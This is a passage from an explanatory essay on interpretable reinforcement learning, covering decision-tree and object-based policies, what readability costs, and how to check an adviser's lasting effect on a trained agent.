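VIPER's trees matched the original networks' performance on balancing a pole, a toy version of Pong, and a variant of Atari Pong that gave object positions as numbers instead of pixels. The researchers could also prove that the tree for toy Pong never loses, which would be very hard to prove for a deep network. Delfosse and colleagues found SCoBots competitive with ordinary deep agents on Atari games. A policy can therefore be readable without performing worse, at least in tasks that a short list of objects describes well.

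Later work has tried to remove the remaining manual steps. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) adds object detectors that learn without human labels and turns the policy into a set of rules. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, the 2026 work whose agent got stuck when the goal and lava moved, trains the tree directly rather than as an approximation of a network, which could be inaccurate.

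### What readability costs

The main drawback of these designs is that someone has to choose the concepts. If the list for the wet floor contains positions but no colours, the agent can't learn "keep off blue", however clearly the adviser explains it. It may learn "keep away from the left wall" instead, because no better rule is available. But the designer would see that rule in the tree and could add colour to the list.

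Learned object detectors reduce this work but bring back some of the original problem. A rule such as "if the ball is above the paddle, move up" is easy to read, but its meaning depends on what the detector marks as the ball. If the detector sometimes marks a bright piece of background instead, the agent will misbehave even though the rule looks correct.

Size is another limit. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 endings. A person can follow the at most ten comparisons behind any single decision, but would struggle to say what the whole tree does. Cutting the tree down makes it easier to read but may lower its score.

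I think these drawbacks are usually acceptable for a robot that sorts parts by position and colour, because the concepts are obvious and an adviser can check the result before the robot moves. They are much harder to justify for the cable and cloth-like objects in some robot experiments, because a short list of numbers can't describe their shapes.

### What is left of the advice after training

An adviser's ratings or rules are easy to keep in a readable file, but it is harder to find out how much they still affect the trained agent, even when its policy is a table.

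Dagenais and David published maps of the final policies on the frozen lake. Advised agents had explored more squares and had higher probabilities for their preferred moves. But these maps reflect both advice and experience. If the agents used the basic policy gradient, the move probabilities on a square changed only when the agent crossed that square on the way to the goal. On squares off every successful route, the probability of a move into a hole would still be exactly 0.16 after 10,000 episodes. On the main route, successful crossings would have changed the probabilities, and an unadvised agent that found the same route might end up with similar ones. The advice would then be easiest to see on squares that the trained agent hardly ever visits, although its largest effect was helping the agent find the route.

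Measuring that effect still requires a comparison with unadvised agents. The comparison is much easier with a table than with a network, because each table entry has the same meaning in every agent. A hidden unit in one DQN has no particular relation to the unit in the same position in another.

A decision tree extracted from a guided DQN can introduce an error of its own. Suppose the DQN learned from its adviser to avoid blue, and blue squares always lay along the left wall in training. A tree trained on those floors can imitate the DQN perfectly by checking only for blue next to the robot or only for the wall, and the choice may depend on which feature the program tries first. If it picks the wall, the tree will make it look as if the DQN misunderstood the adviser when it didn't. Unlike a preference tree, which ranks states by a reward, this tree could also replace the DQN and control the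 robot, which would then avoid the wall instead of blue.

The remedy is to show the DQN new floors with blue squares in the middle of the room and train the tree on the DQN's choices there as well. The DQN needs no further training for this, and nobody has to walk the robot through the wet squares.
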